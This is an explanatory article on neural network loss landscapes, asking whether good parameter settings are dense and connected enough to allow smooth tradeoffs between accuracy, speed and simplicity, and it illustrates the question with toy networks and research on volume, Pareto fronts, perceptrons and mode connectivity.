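# Whether good parameter settings in neural networks are dense enough for smooth tradeoffs between speed, accuracy and simplicity

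## What does it mean for good parameter settings to be dense?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. It takes an input, such as the pixels of an image, passes it through layers of simple units that multiply and add, and produces an output. The parameters determine what output the network gives for each input. Large language models have billions of parameters. Every possible assignment of values to the parameters is a point in parameter space, which has one dimension for each parameter.

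Training is a search through parameter space for a point with low loss, where the loss is a number that measures error on the data. Sun, Li and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks*, write it as an average over n examples:

F(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(yᵢ, f_θ(xᵢ))

Here θ stands for all the parameters, f_θ(xᵢ) is the network's output on the i-th input, yᵢ is the correct output, and ℓ measures the mismatch between the two. Training usually starts from random parameters and changes them a little at a time in a direction that lowers F.

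Very different parameter settings can have the same loss. The solution set consists of all settings whose loss is below a stated threshold, and its shape can change considerably with the threshold.

Even a vast, connected solution set containing many kinds of networks would not by itself show that one could move a trained network through the set in small steps, giving up a little accuracy for a network that runs faster or has a simpler description. Speed here refers to the computation a network uses when it runs, not how long it took to train. If such trades were possible in general, any algorithm a network learned would have to add enough accuracy to justify its computation and complexity, at the prevailing rate of exchange between the three.

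The word "dense" hides several different claims in this line of thought. In mathematics a set is dense when every neighbourhood, however small, contains one of its members. The claims about neural networks are looser than that, and there are at least five of them:

1. The solution set is large.
2. The solution set is connected, meaning that a continuous path inside it joins any two of its members.
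3. Good settings are common near a given network, so that a small random change has a fair chance of hitting one.
4. Settings in the solution set differ in speed or simplicity.
5. A network can exchange loss for speed or simplicity in small steps.

The sliding idea depends on smooth exchange, the last claim on the list. Much of the research concerns the other four claims, which together do not imply smooth exchange. A network with two weights is enough to show most of this. The calculations below are illustrations, not evidence about large networks.

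### A network with two weights

Suppose a network multiplies its input x by a and then by b, so it outputs abx. Its task is to return x unchanged, and its loss is (ab − 1)², which is zero exactly when ab = 1. Sun and colleagues use the same function as their simplest example of a linear network. The network's perfect settings form two curved branches, one where a and b are both positive, as at (1, 1), and one where both are negative, as at (−1, −1).

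With a threshold of 0.01, this solution set contains every pair whose product lies between 0.9 and 1.1. These pairs form a strip around each branch. The strip gets thinner as a grows, but so slowly that its total area is infinite.

Yet the set is in two pieces, so a large set of good settings need not be connected. Any continuous path from (1, 1) to (−1, −1) takes a from 1 to −1, so it must pass through a = 0, where ab = 0 and the loss is 1. The straight line between the two settings does as well as any path can, since its loss peaks at exactly 1, at the origin. The two pieces join only if the threshold rises to 1, which is the loss of a network that outputs zero for every input.

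The split also occurs when the weights are matrices rather than single numbers. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues, 2025) studies linear networks in which every layer is a square matrix of the same size and the data have full rank. It proves that with l layers, the zero-loss settings form 2^(l−1) separate pieces, whatever the size of the matrices. Two layers give two pieces, as above, and three layers give four. The paper also finds that adding a skip connection, which carries the input around some of the layers, to a three-layer network with one weight per layer reduces the number of pieces from four to three.

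A different change to the toy network, adding a second hidden unit, removes the split altogether. A hidden unit is a value between input and output, like ax in the original network. With two of them, the network outputs (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂)x, and perfect settings satisfy a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = 1. (The count by Zhao and colleagues does not apply here, because the weights no longer form square matrices.) A path of perfect settings now runs from a₁ = b₁ = 1 to a₁ = b₁ = −1, with the second unit's weights at zero at both ends. Along this path the two weight vectors rotate together, a = b = (cos t, sin t), as t goes from 0 to π. The loss stays at zero because a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = cos² t + sin² t = 1 throughout. When the first unit's weights pass through zero, the second unit produces the whole output.

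Researchers have found nearly flat paths of this sort between separately trained image networks, a property known as mode connectivity. The loss barely changes along such a path, so moving along it doesn't trade accuracy for speed or simplicity.

### Better neighbours

For settings near a trained network, *Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) defines solution density as the probability that adding random Gaussian noise of size σ to all the network's parameters improves its score by at least a margin m. In the paper's experiments on language models, this density rose with model size, and the improving settings took up a negligible share of the neighbourhood around small models.

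Solution density depends heavily on σ and m, as the two-weight network shows. At a = b = 0.9, the loss is 0.0361. Noise with σ = 0.05 lowers it by at least 0.01 about one time in three, but noise with σ = 0.005 does so only about five times in a million. With no margin, nearly half of all sufficiently small changes lower the loss, as they would for any network on a smooth slope. At a perfect setting such as (1, 1), the density is zero for any positive margin because no setting has a lower loss. Saying that good settings are "dense nearby" therefore means little without specifying the neighbourhood, the margin and the starting point.

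A more basic problem is that finding more accurate settings nearby does not show that any nearby settings are faster or simpler. Suppose simplicity in the toy network means small weights, measured by the squared norm a² + b², which is 1.62 at the centre (0.9, 0.9). For any pair of numbers, a² + b² is at least 2ab. A neighbour with lower loss must have a product ab above 0.81, so its squared norm must be above 1.62, which makes it less simple than the centre. Gan and Isola scored their perturbed models on task performance but not on speed or simplicity, so the density they measured could be high whether or not faster or simpler networks lay nearby. They did find a tradeoff between tasks, since the changes that most improved one task tended to hurt performance on others.

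### Slack, fronts and exchange rates

Settings in the solution set can differ in simplicity. The toy network computes the same function at a = 10, b = 0.1 as at a = b = 1, but the squared norm of its weights is 100.01 at the first setting and 2 at the second. Moving along the branch from the first to the second makes the weights about fifty times simpler by this measure, without changing accuracy.

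That improvement requires giving nothing up, though, so it isn't a tradeoff. Tradeoffs begin once no such improvements remain. Whether there is an improvement also depends on the measure. Both settings perform the same two multiplications, so settings along this stretch of the solution set vary greatly in norm but not at all in speed.

*Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) defines a setting as Pareto optimal if no other setting does better on one objective without doing worse on another. The Pareto front is the set of all such settings, usually drawn as a curve of the values they achieve, with cost on one axis and loss on the other. The slope of the curve at a point is the exchange rate there, meaning how much extra loss one must accept to reduce cost by one unit.

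To find the front of the two-weight network, add a penalty for large weights and minimise the sum

(ab − 1)² + p(a² + b²)

where p works as a price. For a given positive product ab, the cheapest choice is a = b, with squared norm 2ab. Writing s for the product, the sum becomes (s − 1)² + 2ps, and its minimum is at s = 1 − p, so long as p is below 1. The loss is then p² and the squared norm is 2(1 − p).

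| Price p | Product ab | Loss | Squared norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 1.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |

A small increase dp in p adds 2p·dp to the loss and takes 2·dp off the squared norm, so the exchange rate between them is p. This is the ideal case of a smooth tradeoff, because each value of p picks out one point on the front and a small change in p moves the weights only a small distance. The first reductions in the squared norm also add very little loss. The exchange rate starts from zero because a small step away from a smooth minimum raises the loss only in proportion to the square of the step's length.

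This tradeoff takes place within one branch of the network whose solution set is in two pieces. Adding the second hidden unit joins the branches but doesn't change the front, because each unit still needs a squared norm of at least twice the product of its weights. So in this example, connecting the branches doesn't improve the tradeoff. Each point on the front corresponds to a positive setting and a negative one with identical loss and norm. A list of optimal networks could therefore switch between the branches and still look smooth on a chart, but changing one network's weights in small steps to follow that list would mean crossing the barrier of height 1.

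A Pareto front may also shrink to a single point, leaving no tradeoff. Hu and colleagues show this for linear networks that learn several tasks at once. If the shared hidden layer has at least as many units as there are tasks, every task can reach its best loss simultaneously, and they note that the same holds for sufficiently wide non-linear networks. Extra width can therefore remove a tradeoff between accuracy on different tasks, but it can't remove the tradeoff between accuracy and speed in the same way, because a wider network needs more computation.

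### Where the small steps run out

Suppose the cost is the number of hidden units in use, which is closer to speed than the squared norm is. The two-unit network from earlier still has a large, connected solution set, and its members differ in speed because some use one unit and others use two. If the network starts slightly short of perfect, with the first unit at 0.9 and the second idle, nearly half of all small enough changes improve it. All four of the other claims hold, but the front has only two points: one unit with loss 0, and no units with loss 1. A second unit adds to the cost without lowering the loss any further. Along the rotating path, the second unit's share of the work can shrink gradually, but the number of units in use falls only when that share is exactly zero.

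Removing one unit from a real network with thousands of them may be a small step, but that depends on how much the units rely on each other. If a hundred units are useful only in combination, removing one may destroy most of the benefit while saving only a hundredth of their computation.

Suppose three networks with this kind of cost structure have (cost, loss) pairs of (1, 1.0), (2, 0.8) and (3, 0.2). All three are Pareto optimal, since each reduction in cost raises the loss. Reducing the cost from 3 to 2 raises the loss by 0.6, while reducing it from 2 to 1 raises the loss by only 0.2. Now suppose we choose the network that minimizes loss plus w times cost. The totals are 1.0 + w, 0.8 + 2w and 0.2 + 3w. The second network beats the third only if w is above 0.6 and beats the first only if w is below 0.2, so no value of w selects it. When w rises past 0.4, the choice switches from the third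 network directly to the first, and the loss jumps from 0.2 to 1.0.

The University of Milan course notes *Decision Methods and Models* call an option like the middle network "unsupported". Boyd and Vandenberghe's Stanford slides, *Convex Optimization*, state that varying the weights on the objectives recovers almost every Pareto optimal point when the problem is convex. Convex roughly means that a mixture of two settings is never worse on any objective than the same mixture of their values on that objective. Neural network losses are generally not convex. In an MIT lecture, de Weck and Willcox warn that weighted sums miss the non-convex parts of a front, and that evenly spaced weights can give bunched solutions even where the method works. *Pareto Multi-Task Learning* (2019) gives the same warning for networks that learn several tasks. Hu and colleagues found the problem even in two-layer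 linear networks. In their example with three tasks and one hidden unit, the setting that balances the tasks sits in a valley that no choice of weights on the tasks can reach.

A limit on cost may find networks that a fixed penalty per unit of cost misses. For instance, minimizing the loss with cost capped at 2 selects the middle network. So "no smooth exchange" can mean two things. The intermediate networks may not exist, as in the unit-counting example, or they may exist but a fixed penalty may miss them. Only the first makes small steps impossible, but the second matters because ordinary training with a penalty keeps the penalty per unit of cost fixed.

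Adding one more layer to the smooth toy network makes the best setting skip intermediate networks. Let the output be abcx, with loss (abc − 1)² and penalty p(a² + b² + c²). When p is small, the best setting again gives up a little accuracy for smaller weights. At p ≈ 0.397, where the product has fallen to 0.5 and the loss is 0.25, the best setting jumps to all weights zero, with a loss of 1. Networks with losses between these two values exist. For example, limiting the squared norm to 1 gives a loss of about 0.65, but no value of p makes that network the best choice. If the penalty coefficient p rose slowly and the network changed only by small local adjustments, its weights would stay above zero past the switching point, until p ≈ 0.472 and a loss of about 0.56, and then collapse to zero.

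*Phase Transitions between Accuracy Regimes in L2 regularized Deep Neural Networks* (2025) summarises earlier research on simple linear networks that found a contrast similar to the one between two layers and three. That research used the same squared-norm penalty, known as L2 regularisation. As the penalty grows towards the point where the network stops learning anything, shallow networks change continuously, while deeper ones change abruptly.

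In *Phase transitions reveal hierarchical structure in deep neural networks*, Ersoy, Cardozo Licha and Wiesner (2025) found both connected solutions and sudden jumps in error in the same network. The network had two hidden layers of 128 units and learned to classify handwritten digits. They raised the L2 penalty gradually and retrained at each step. The error rose gently except at five points, where it jumped and the network stopped recognising particular digits. Three networks that started from different solutions produced nearly identical error curves, and changing the learning rate left the jumps in place. Ersoy and colleagues then tested whether separately trained solutions were connected by pulling one gradually towards another and retraining at each step. The error along the way fluctuated by only about 1% of its maximum. That maximum, 2.3, is roughly the error from guessing at random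 among ten digits.

Their explanation of the jumps matches the one suggested by the three-layer toy. Where the error surface is concave, the penalised loss has two separate minima, and above a critical penalty strength, the one with smaller weights has the lower loss. If so, the penalty causes the jumps, and networks with intermediate error may well exist among the settings it skips. The experiment used a small network on an easy task and penalised the size of the weights, so it tests only one crude measure of simplicity and doesn't address speed.

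## How much of parameter space do good solutions fill?

A solution set can extend in hundreds of thousands of independent directions and still fill almost none of parameter space, much as an infinitely thin sheet has area but no volume. The first of the five claims, that the solution set is large, can therefore be true of the set's dimension without being true of its volume.

### Counting equations

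The dimension comes from comparing the number of parameters with the number of conditions they must satisfy. Fitting one training example exactly means satisfying one equation, f_θ(xᵢ) = yᵢ. With n parameters, one equation usually leaves a surface of n − 1 dimensions, and each further independent equation removes another dimension. *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* (Cooper, 2018) makes this precise for networks with more parameters than training examples and with smooth activation functions (the non-linear functions that units apply to their inputs). With d examples, the settings that fit every example exactly "generically" form a smooth set of dimension n − d.

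The two-weight network has two parameters and one equation, ab = 1, so its perfect settings form a curve. A network with a million parameters that had to produce one number for each of 10,000 examples would have 10,000 equations and a solution set of 990,000 dimensions. If it had to produce ten numbers per example, it would have 100,000 equations, and the solution set would still have 900,000 dimensions.

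This count holds only generically. It may fail for a particular dataset, and although an arbitrarily small change to the labels will restore it, the solution set may then be empty. Suppose the toy network with two hidden units, which outputs (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂)x, must return 1, 2 and 3 for the inputs 1, 2 and 3. Four parameters minus three equations should leave one dimension, but all three equations reduce to a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = 1, so the solution set has three dimensions. If the last label changes from 3 to 3.001, the solution set becomes empty, because the network can only multiply its input by a fixed number.

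Cooper shows that exact solutions exist for feedforward networks whose last hidden layer has at least as many units as there are examples, by constructing weights that fit any labels. Such networks are very wide. *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020) predicts that exact solutions also exist at much smaller widths, but notes that less is known about those networks, which include most of the networks in use.

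The argument fails for large language models because they train on far more tokens (words or pieces of words) than they have parameters, and each token supplies at least one equation. With ten billion parameters and a trillion tokens, n − d is negative. This alone doesn't rule out exact solutions, since equations from real text may overlap like the three in the toy example. The loss is a separate obstacle because it reaches zero only if the model gives probability 1 to every token that actually comes next, which is impossible when the same context has different continuations in the training data. Even without such conflicts, the usual way of turning outputs into probabilities reaches 1 only in the limit of infinitely large outputs.

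Language models can still have many settings whose loss is below some positive threshold. Because the loss changes continuously, any setting strictly below the threshold has a small ball of other settings around it that are also below the threshold. The solution set therefore has the full n dimensions, and its dimension no longer distinguishes an easy problem from a hard one.

*Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues, 2026) measures the size of a solution set by its intrinsic dimension, the smallest dimension at which a random flat slice of parameter space hits the set with probability one. A lower value means the set is easier to hit. The idea comes from Li and colleagues (2018), who trained networks inside random low-dimensional slices and looked for the smallest slice in which training still worked. Intrinsic dimension agrees with counting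 equations when the solution set is flat, but may not when it is curved. For example, counting suggests that a random line should hit the curve ab = 1, but the line a + b = 1 passes between the curve's two branches, as do all lines close to it. The curve's intrinsic dimension is therefore 2, the highest possible value in a plane. Any bounded solution set also gets the highest possible value, however large it is, so Araya and colleagues suggest looser versions for practical use, such as thickening the set slightly or accepting a probability just below one.

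### From dimension to volume

If some error is allowed, the good settings fill a region around the exact solutions, and the share of parameter space they fill depends on how many independent directions raise the loss. Suppose there are two parameters, x and y, each between −1 and 1, and a setting is good if its loss is below 0.0001. If the loss is x², x must be within 0.01 of zero but y can be anything, so the good settings fill 1% of the box. If the loss is x² + y², the good settings form a disc of radius 0.01, which fills about 0.008% of the box.

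The gap widens as the threshold tightens. Dividing it by 100 makes the strip ten times smaller and the disc a hundred times smaller. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, turn this rate of shrinkage into a measure of complexity. Let V(ε) be the volume of settings near a minimum whose loss is within ε of the minimum's loss. As ε approaches zero,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m−1)

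where c is a constant. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, and m, called the multiplicity, is a whole number that is 1 in the simplest cases. A lower λ means that more volume survives as the threshold tightens. In terms of information, each halving of ε adds about λ bits to the description needed to pick out a good setting.

| Loss | λ | Share of box with loss below 0.0001 | Share with loss below 0.000001 |
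|---|---|---|---|
| x² + y² | 1 | 0.008% | 0.00008% |
| x² | 1/2 | 1% | 0.1% |
| x²y² | 1/2 (m = 2) | 5.6% | 0.8% |
| x²y⁴ | 1/4 | 19% | 6% |

In a conventional statistical model, where every parameter matters independently, λ is half the number of parameters. Neural networks usually have directions in which the loss rises more slowly than quadratically or doesn't rise at all, which lowers λ.

The coefficient also shows how a solution set can have very many dimensions and negligible volume. Under Cooper's conditions, when the equations are independent, the loss curves upwards in d directions and is flat to second order in the other n − d, so λ is d/2. For the network with a million parameters and 10,000 examples, the solution set has 990,000 dimensions, but λ is 5,000, so halving an already small threshold divides the nearby volume by 2^5000, a number with about 1,500 digits.

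The third loss in the table, x²y², is the loss of the two-weight network when its task is to output zero for every input. Weights that do this accurately enough fill 5.6% of the box. If the task is to halve the input, so that the product of the weights must be close to 0.5, the share is about 0.7%. The network can output zero if either weight is near zero, but to halve the input, each value of one weight needs a particular value of the other. So even before training, the architecture makes the simpler function fill more of parameter space.

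Lau and colleagues estimate λ in large networks by taking a noisy random walk around the trained weights and measuring how much the loss rises on average. In ResNet-18, an image classifier, higher learning rates, smaller training batches and more momentum (carrying over part of each previous step) were each associated with a lower λ and better test accuracy. The estimate depends partly on how far the walk can move from the trained weights. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) points out that widening the region around the weights can only lower λ or leave it unchanged, because a region's λ is the lowest λ of any point in it.

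λ measures simplicity by how precisely the weights must be set, and it may not agree with other measures. Every perfect setting of the two-weight network has λ = 1/2, including (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), even though their squared norms differ by a factor of fifty. A low λ also doesn't make a network faster.

### The odds of guessing a trained network

*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) estimates how likely random weights are to reproduce a trained language model. The model is Pythia 31M, a small model with about 31 million parameters, and the random weights are drawn from the distribution used to initialize it. Weights count as a match if they make almost the same predictions as the trained model, with an average Kullback–Leibler divergence of less than 0.01 nats over 20 passages of text. (The divergence is zero when two models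 assign identical probabilities.) The estimated probability is 1 in 10^360,000,000, a number with about twelve zeros for each parameter.

That figure is probably too pessimistic, even for what it measures. Scherlis and Belrose start at the trained weights, move in a random direction until the predictions differ too much, and record the distance r. The volume depends on the average of rⁿ, where n is the number of parameters. With n in the millions, rare directions with unusually large r contribute nearly all of the volume, and a limited sample will almost certainly miss them. Scherlis and Belrose improved the estimate greatly by sampling flatter directions more often, but they say it is still unclear how close the estimate is to the true volume.

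The estimate also covers only the neighbourhood of this particular model, and includes a network only if it and every network on the straight line between it and the model behave like the model. This excludes equally accurate models that make different predictions. The estimated probability is low partly because the initialization distribution makes weights far from zero very unlikely, so it reflects how far training moved the weights as well as how precisely they must be set.

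As Scherlis and Belrose tightened the divergence limit, the volume around Pythia shrank roughly in proportion to the limit raised to the power n/2, where n is the number of parameters, as it would if every parameter mattered. This seems to conflict with the much lower learning coefficients other researchers have measured. They suggest two explanations: divergence from a specific model is a stricter test than low loss, and their initialization distribution limits how much volume a flat direction can add.

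On a small enough problem, though, random guessing can find good weights. In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang et al. (2023) drew random weights until a network classified all its training examples correctly. With very few examples, these networks did about as well on test data as networks trained by the usual method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights in small steps, each calculated from a small batch of data. Guessing soon becomes impractical as the number of examples grows. If a random network had an even chance of getting each two-way label right, about one guess in a thousand would fit ten labels, and about one in 10^30 would fit a hundred.

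Chiang and colleagues take this as support for the volume hypothesis, the idea that networks generalize to new data because the settings that generalize take up more of parameter space than those that only fit the training examples. Settings that fit the training examples but generalize badly do exist. The slides for *Loss Landscapes are all you need* (2023) show networks that fit 11 training points after also being trained to get five test points wrong. Under the hypothesis, such settings are too rare to turn up by chance.

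Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, prove a version of this for networks of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. They draw the weights uniformly from all settings that fit the training data to within a small tolerance. Suppose the network has D layers of W units, but a much smaller network with w units per layer could compute the true function. The large network can then contain the small one, using w units in each layer and leaving the rest spare. Only the weights into the w useful units need particular values, which are near zero for connections from spare units. These make up about wWD of the network's roughly W²D weights. The weights into the spare units can take almost any value. With w = 5, W = 100 and D = 10, only about 5,000 of the 100,000 weights need to be near particular values.

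If each of the 5,000 has one chance in q of being close enough, good settings make up at least q^(−wWD) of parameter space. A setting that gets a fraction t of new inputs wrong fits n random training examples with probability (1 − t)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−tn), so the share of bad settings that fit the data shrinks exponentially as n grows. Once tn is well above wWD log q, good settings take up more of parameter space than the bad ones that still fit. With high probability, a randomly chosen network that fits the data therefore has an error of at most about wWD log q / n. For weights that vary continuously, log q also grows with the depth of the small network, because small errors in the weights can build up from layer to layer.

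*Geometry and Local Recovery of Global Minima of Two-layer Neural Networks* (2023) describes most of the exact solutions of an overparameterized network as generalizing badly. This doesn't contradict Madhow and Wang, whose bound guarantees nothing when there is too little data (n smaller than wWD). Even with plenty of data, the random networks wouldn't be faster than others of the same size, because their spare units still take computation unless someone removes them. So although simpler solutions fill more volume, they don't automatically need less computation.

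Other experiments show limits to what volume can explain. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, compared random and SGD-trained networks that both fit a small training set perfectly. Extra width helped the networks generalize, but the benefit came from SGD rather than the architecture. Extra depth hurt both kinds of network in a similar way, which points to the architecture. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, trained image classifiers on datasets of different sizes, then estimated the volume around each one using only a small dataset to compute the loss. The networks trained on more data classified new images far better, yet had much less volume around them. They also fit the small dataset, but training on that dataset alone never found them. Fan and colleagues measured volume along random directions, so their absolute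 numbers have the same weakness as the first Pythia estimates, but the differences between networks were very large. On this evidence, the settings that fit a small dataset and have the most volume around them generalize better than most alternatives, but much worse than the best ones.

### Volume without new behaviour

Some of the volume consists of different settings that compute the same function, like (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) in the two-weight network. ReLU units allow the same rescaling of incoming weights against outgoing ones. The scaling factor has no upper limit, so a solution set can have infinite volume unless the weights are bounded or large weights count for less. Scherlis and Belrose encountered a simpler version of this problem in a network that classifies handwritten digits. Several pixels were blank in every test image, so the weights attached to them could take any value without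 changing the measured behaviour.

Swapping two hidden units, together with all their connections, also leaves the output unchanged. A layer of 1,000 different units has 1,000! equivalent orderings, a number with 2,568 digits. *Position* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2026) recommends treating all of these copies as a single point. Researchers also use such swaps to line up separately trained networks before comparing them. The copies hardly affect the odds of guessing Pythia. Ten layers of 1,000 interchangeable units would improve the odds by a factor of 1 followed by about 26,000 zeros, but the estimate has 360 million zeros.

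Counting dimensions doesn't distinguish these copies from settings that behave differently. The curve ab = 1 is one-dimensional and consists entirely of copies. Now suppose a model outputs w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² and must return 0 for x = 0 and 1 for x = 1. Three parameters and two equations again leave one dimension, the line where w₀ = 0 and w₁ + w₂ = 1, but each point on this line gives a different function. For x = 2, the model returns 2 when w₁ = 1 and 4 when w₁ = 0. Moving along the line changes the model's outputs on inputs it hasn't seen, while the training loss stays at zero.

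The redundancy in a solution set depends on the data as well as the network. *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021) studies the extreme case of unlimited data generated by a small network. When a larger network learns this task, its extra units turn the small network's solution into a connected family of solutions in which several units together do what one unit did. For certain activation functions, the paper found no perfect solutions outside this family, so the solution set is large and connected, but all its members compute the same function. All 50 width-10 networks trained in the paper reached essentially zero loss and ended up with groups of duplicated units.

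When data is limited, moving along most dimensions of the solution set can change the network's behaviour. For example, a network with 100 inputs, one layer of 1,000 ReLU units, one output and no biases has 101,000 weights. If each training example removes one dimension, fitting 10,000 examples leaves 91,000. Rescaling the hidden units accounts for 1,000 of these, one per unit, and doesn't change the output. As long as no units are idle or duplicated, moving along the other 90,000 changes the output for some input outside the training set.

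If simplicity is a property of the function a network computes, trading accuracy for simplicity requires networks that behave differently from the original. Scherlis and Belrose's divergence test deliberately excludes such networks, so a small volume by that test is compatible with a much larger volume of networks that have equally low loss but behave differently.

### Weights that can only be plus or minus one

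For one very simple network, the binary perceptron, theorists can calculate how many solutions there are and how they are arranged. The network multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight of +1 or −1 and adds the results. Its training data are m random patterns of +1s and −1s. A setting of the weights is a solution if, for every pattern, the sum divided by √n lies between −κ and κ (in the symmetric version) or is at least κ (in the asymmetric version). The constraint density α = m/n measures how demanding the problem is.

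In the symmetric version with κ = 1, 1,000 weights and 500 patterns, a random setting satisfies any one pattern with probability about 0.683, so it has about a one in 10^83 chance of satisfying all 500. There are 2^1000 possible settings, or about 10^301, so the expected number of solutions is still around 10^218.

Nearly all solutions are isolated, meaning that flipping any one weight breaks at least one constraint. A rough calculation shows why. Flipping a weight shifts every scaled sum by 2/√1000, or about 0.063. In a typical solution, about 22 of the 500 sums are within that distance of a limit. Each has about an even chance of shifting past its limit, so a given flip has only about a one in four million chance of breaking none of those 22 constraints. Even with 1,000 weights, there is almost certainly no safe flip.

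*Origin of the computational hardness for learning with binary synapses* (2014) found this kind of isolation in the binary perceptron at every constraint density, with the solutions lying further apart as the density grows. Later work proved that most solutions of the symmetric version are isolated. Isolation seemed to explain why binary perceptrons are hard to train, since an algorithm that makes small improvements would have little to guide it towards an isolated solution. But several simple algorithms succeed anyway, which isolation didn't explain.

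*Subdominant Dense Clusters Allow for Simple Learning and High Computational Performance* (2015) reports, based on calculations from statistical physics, that rare regions packed with solutions exist alongside the isolated ones. Simple learning rules end up in these regions, where solutions generalize better than typical ones and are more robust to changes in the weights.

The example with 1,000 weights shows how such regions can exist. Suppose all the scaled sums of a solution lie between −0.9 and 0.9. One flip moves a sum by only 0.063, so it can't push any of them past 1, and all 1,000 settings that are one flip away are solutions too. Only about one solution in 10^17 meets this condition, but that still leaves around 10^201 of them.

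Abbe, Li and Sly (2021), in *Binary perceptron*, proved that such regions exist and that an algorithm can reach them. When the constraint density is low enough, the symmetric perceptron has a cluster whose most distant members differ in every weight but are connected by paths that flip one weight at a time and pass only through solutions. The cluster contains an exponentially small fraction of all solutions. Their algorithm first sets most of the weights arbitrarily and finds the patterns whose sums are furthest from zero. It then sets the next block of weights by majority, giving each weight the sign that moves more of those sums towards zero, and repeats this with fewer and fewer patterns. The number of steps grows as n². The density constant in their construction is only about three patterns per billion weights when κ = 1, and they leave open the density at which the cluster breaks up.

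At higher densities, the overlap gap property is a more serious obstacle. The overlap of two settings measures how many weights they share. In its basic form, the property means that any two solutions are either very similar or very different. Flipping a few weights at a time therefore can't turn one solution into a very different one without passing through settings with intermediate overlap, which aren't solutions.

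A stronger form of the property, which also compares solutions to related problems, rules out stable algorithms, meaning those whose answers change only slightly when the patterns change slightly. If we replace the patterns a few at a time until none of the originals remain, a stable algorithm's answers should move gradually away from its first answer, so at some stage the overlap with that first answer must take an intermediate value. If no solutions to the original and altered problems have such an overlap, the algorithm must have failed to solve at least one of the problems.

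*The Overlap Gap Property* (2021) reports that the gap appears in the symmetric perceptron at a density strictly below the one where solutions disappear. *Algorithms and Barriers in the Symmetric Binary Perceptron Model* (2022) uses a version of the property that compares groups of solutions instead of pairs to show that stable algorithms fail. It also shows that online algorithms, which set the weights one at a time without revising them, fail at high enough densities. Neither result rules out that solutions exist or that some algorithm could find them. The argument about stable algorithms does not cover unstable methods, which can easily solve some problems with an overlap gap. Gaussian elimination, for instance, solves large systems of random yes-or-no equations that have such a gap.

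Solutions can't be isolated in this strict sense in networks with continuous weights, because any setting strictly below a loss threshold has neighbours that are also below it. A binary weight can change only by flipping from one extreme to the other. The patterns in the perceptron are also random, without the regularities that a network can exploit in images or text. Some of the perceptron results may still carry over to other networks. The 2015 calculations also found dense regions in deeper networks with discrete weights, and *Learning may need only a few bits of synaptic precision* (2016) found both isolated solutions and dense regions when each weight could take several values. Abbe and colleagues leave open whether wide clusters play a role in more general networks. The proofs of an overlap gap concern random perceptrons and don't establish one for deep networks trained on natural data.

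The perceptron shows that the surroundings of a trained network can be very different from those of a typical solution. Nearly every solution is isolated from the others, but an efficient algorithm can reach one that is connected to solutions across the whole space by a series of single-weight flips.

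## Are good solutions connected to one another?

Researchers who study connectedness in networks with continuous weights usually train two networks and look for a low-loss path between them. The simplest path is a straight line, which mixes the two sets of weights in changing proportions, but it usually passes through settings with high loss. Kuditipudi, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Landscape Connectivity of Low-cost Solutions for Multilayer Nets*, tried a straight line between two VGG-11 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. Along the line, the loss rose as high as 2.34 and accuracy fell as low as 10%, no better than guessing.

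A path's loss barrier is the most that the loss rises along it above the loss at its ends. A high barrier on the straight line between two settings doesn't rule out a curved path with a lower barrier. In the two-weight network, which outputs abx and has loss (ab − 1)², the settings (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) lie on the same branch of perfect settings. The point halfway between them is (1.25, 1.25), where the product is about 1.56 and the loss is about 0.32. To stay on the branch, where the loss is zero, a path has to bend towards the origin.

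### Training a path

In 2018, two groups reported bent low-loss paths between full-sized image classifiers: Garipov and colleagues in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, and Draxler and colleagues in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*. Sun and colleagues describe how each group searched. Garipov and colleagues trained two networks, θ₁ and θ₂, from different random weights and held them fixed. They then joined the two with a curve whose shape depends on a third setting, ψ:

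θ(t) = (1 − t)²θ₁ + 2t(1 − t)ψ + t²θ₂

As t goes from 0 to 1, the curve runs from one network to the other, bending towards ψ. The search adjusts only ψ. At each step it picks a random t, computes the loss of the network at that point on the curve, and changes ψ to lower that loss, so the average loss over the curve falls. In the toy example, ψ = (0.75, 0.75) gives a curve between (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) on which the loss never exceeds 0.0003, less than a thousandth of its peak on the straight line.

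Draxler and colleagues minimised the highest loss on the path instead of the average, because the average can be low even when the path crosses a narrow barrier. A path with a loss of 0.01 over 99% of its length and 2 over the rest has an average loss of only about 0.03. Their method, AutoNEB, starts from the straight line and bends it until all the intermediate points have low loss.

*Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues, 2026) lists the two groups' results. Garipov and colleagues tested three families of convolutional network (ResNet, VGG and Wide ResNet), and the highest training loss on a path between two very deep ResNets was 0.022. Draxler and colleagues tested basic convolutional networks, ResNets and DenseNets, and the highest loss for ResNet-20 was 0.0324. For comparison, a ResNet's loss on CIFAR-10 is around 2.3 before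 training and around 0.01 after.

Whether solutions look isolated can depend on which slice of parameter space one plots. Garipov and colleagues trained a 164-layer ResNet three times and plotted the loss on the plane through the three solutions. Each solution sat in its own basin, separated from the others by barriers of higher loss. They then plotted the plane through two of those solutions and a third point found by training, and there a curve of nearly constant loss connected the two solutions.

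### Repeating the experiment

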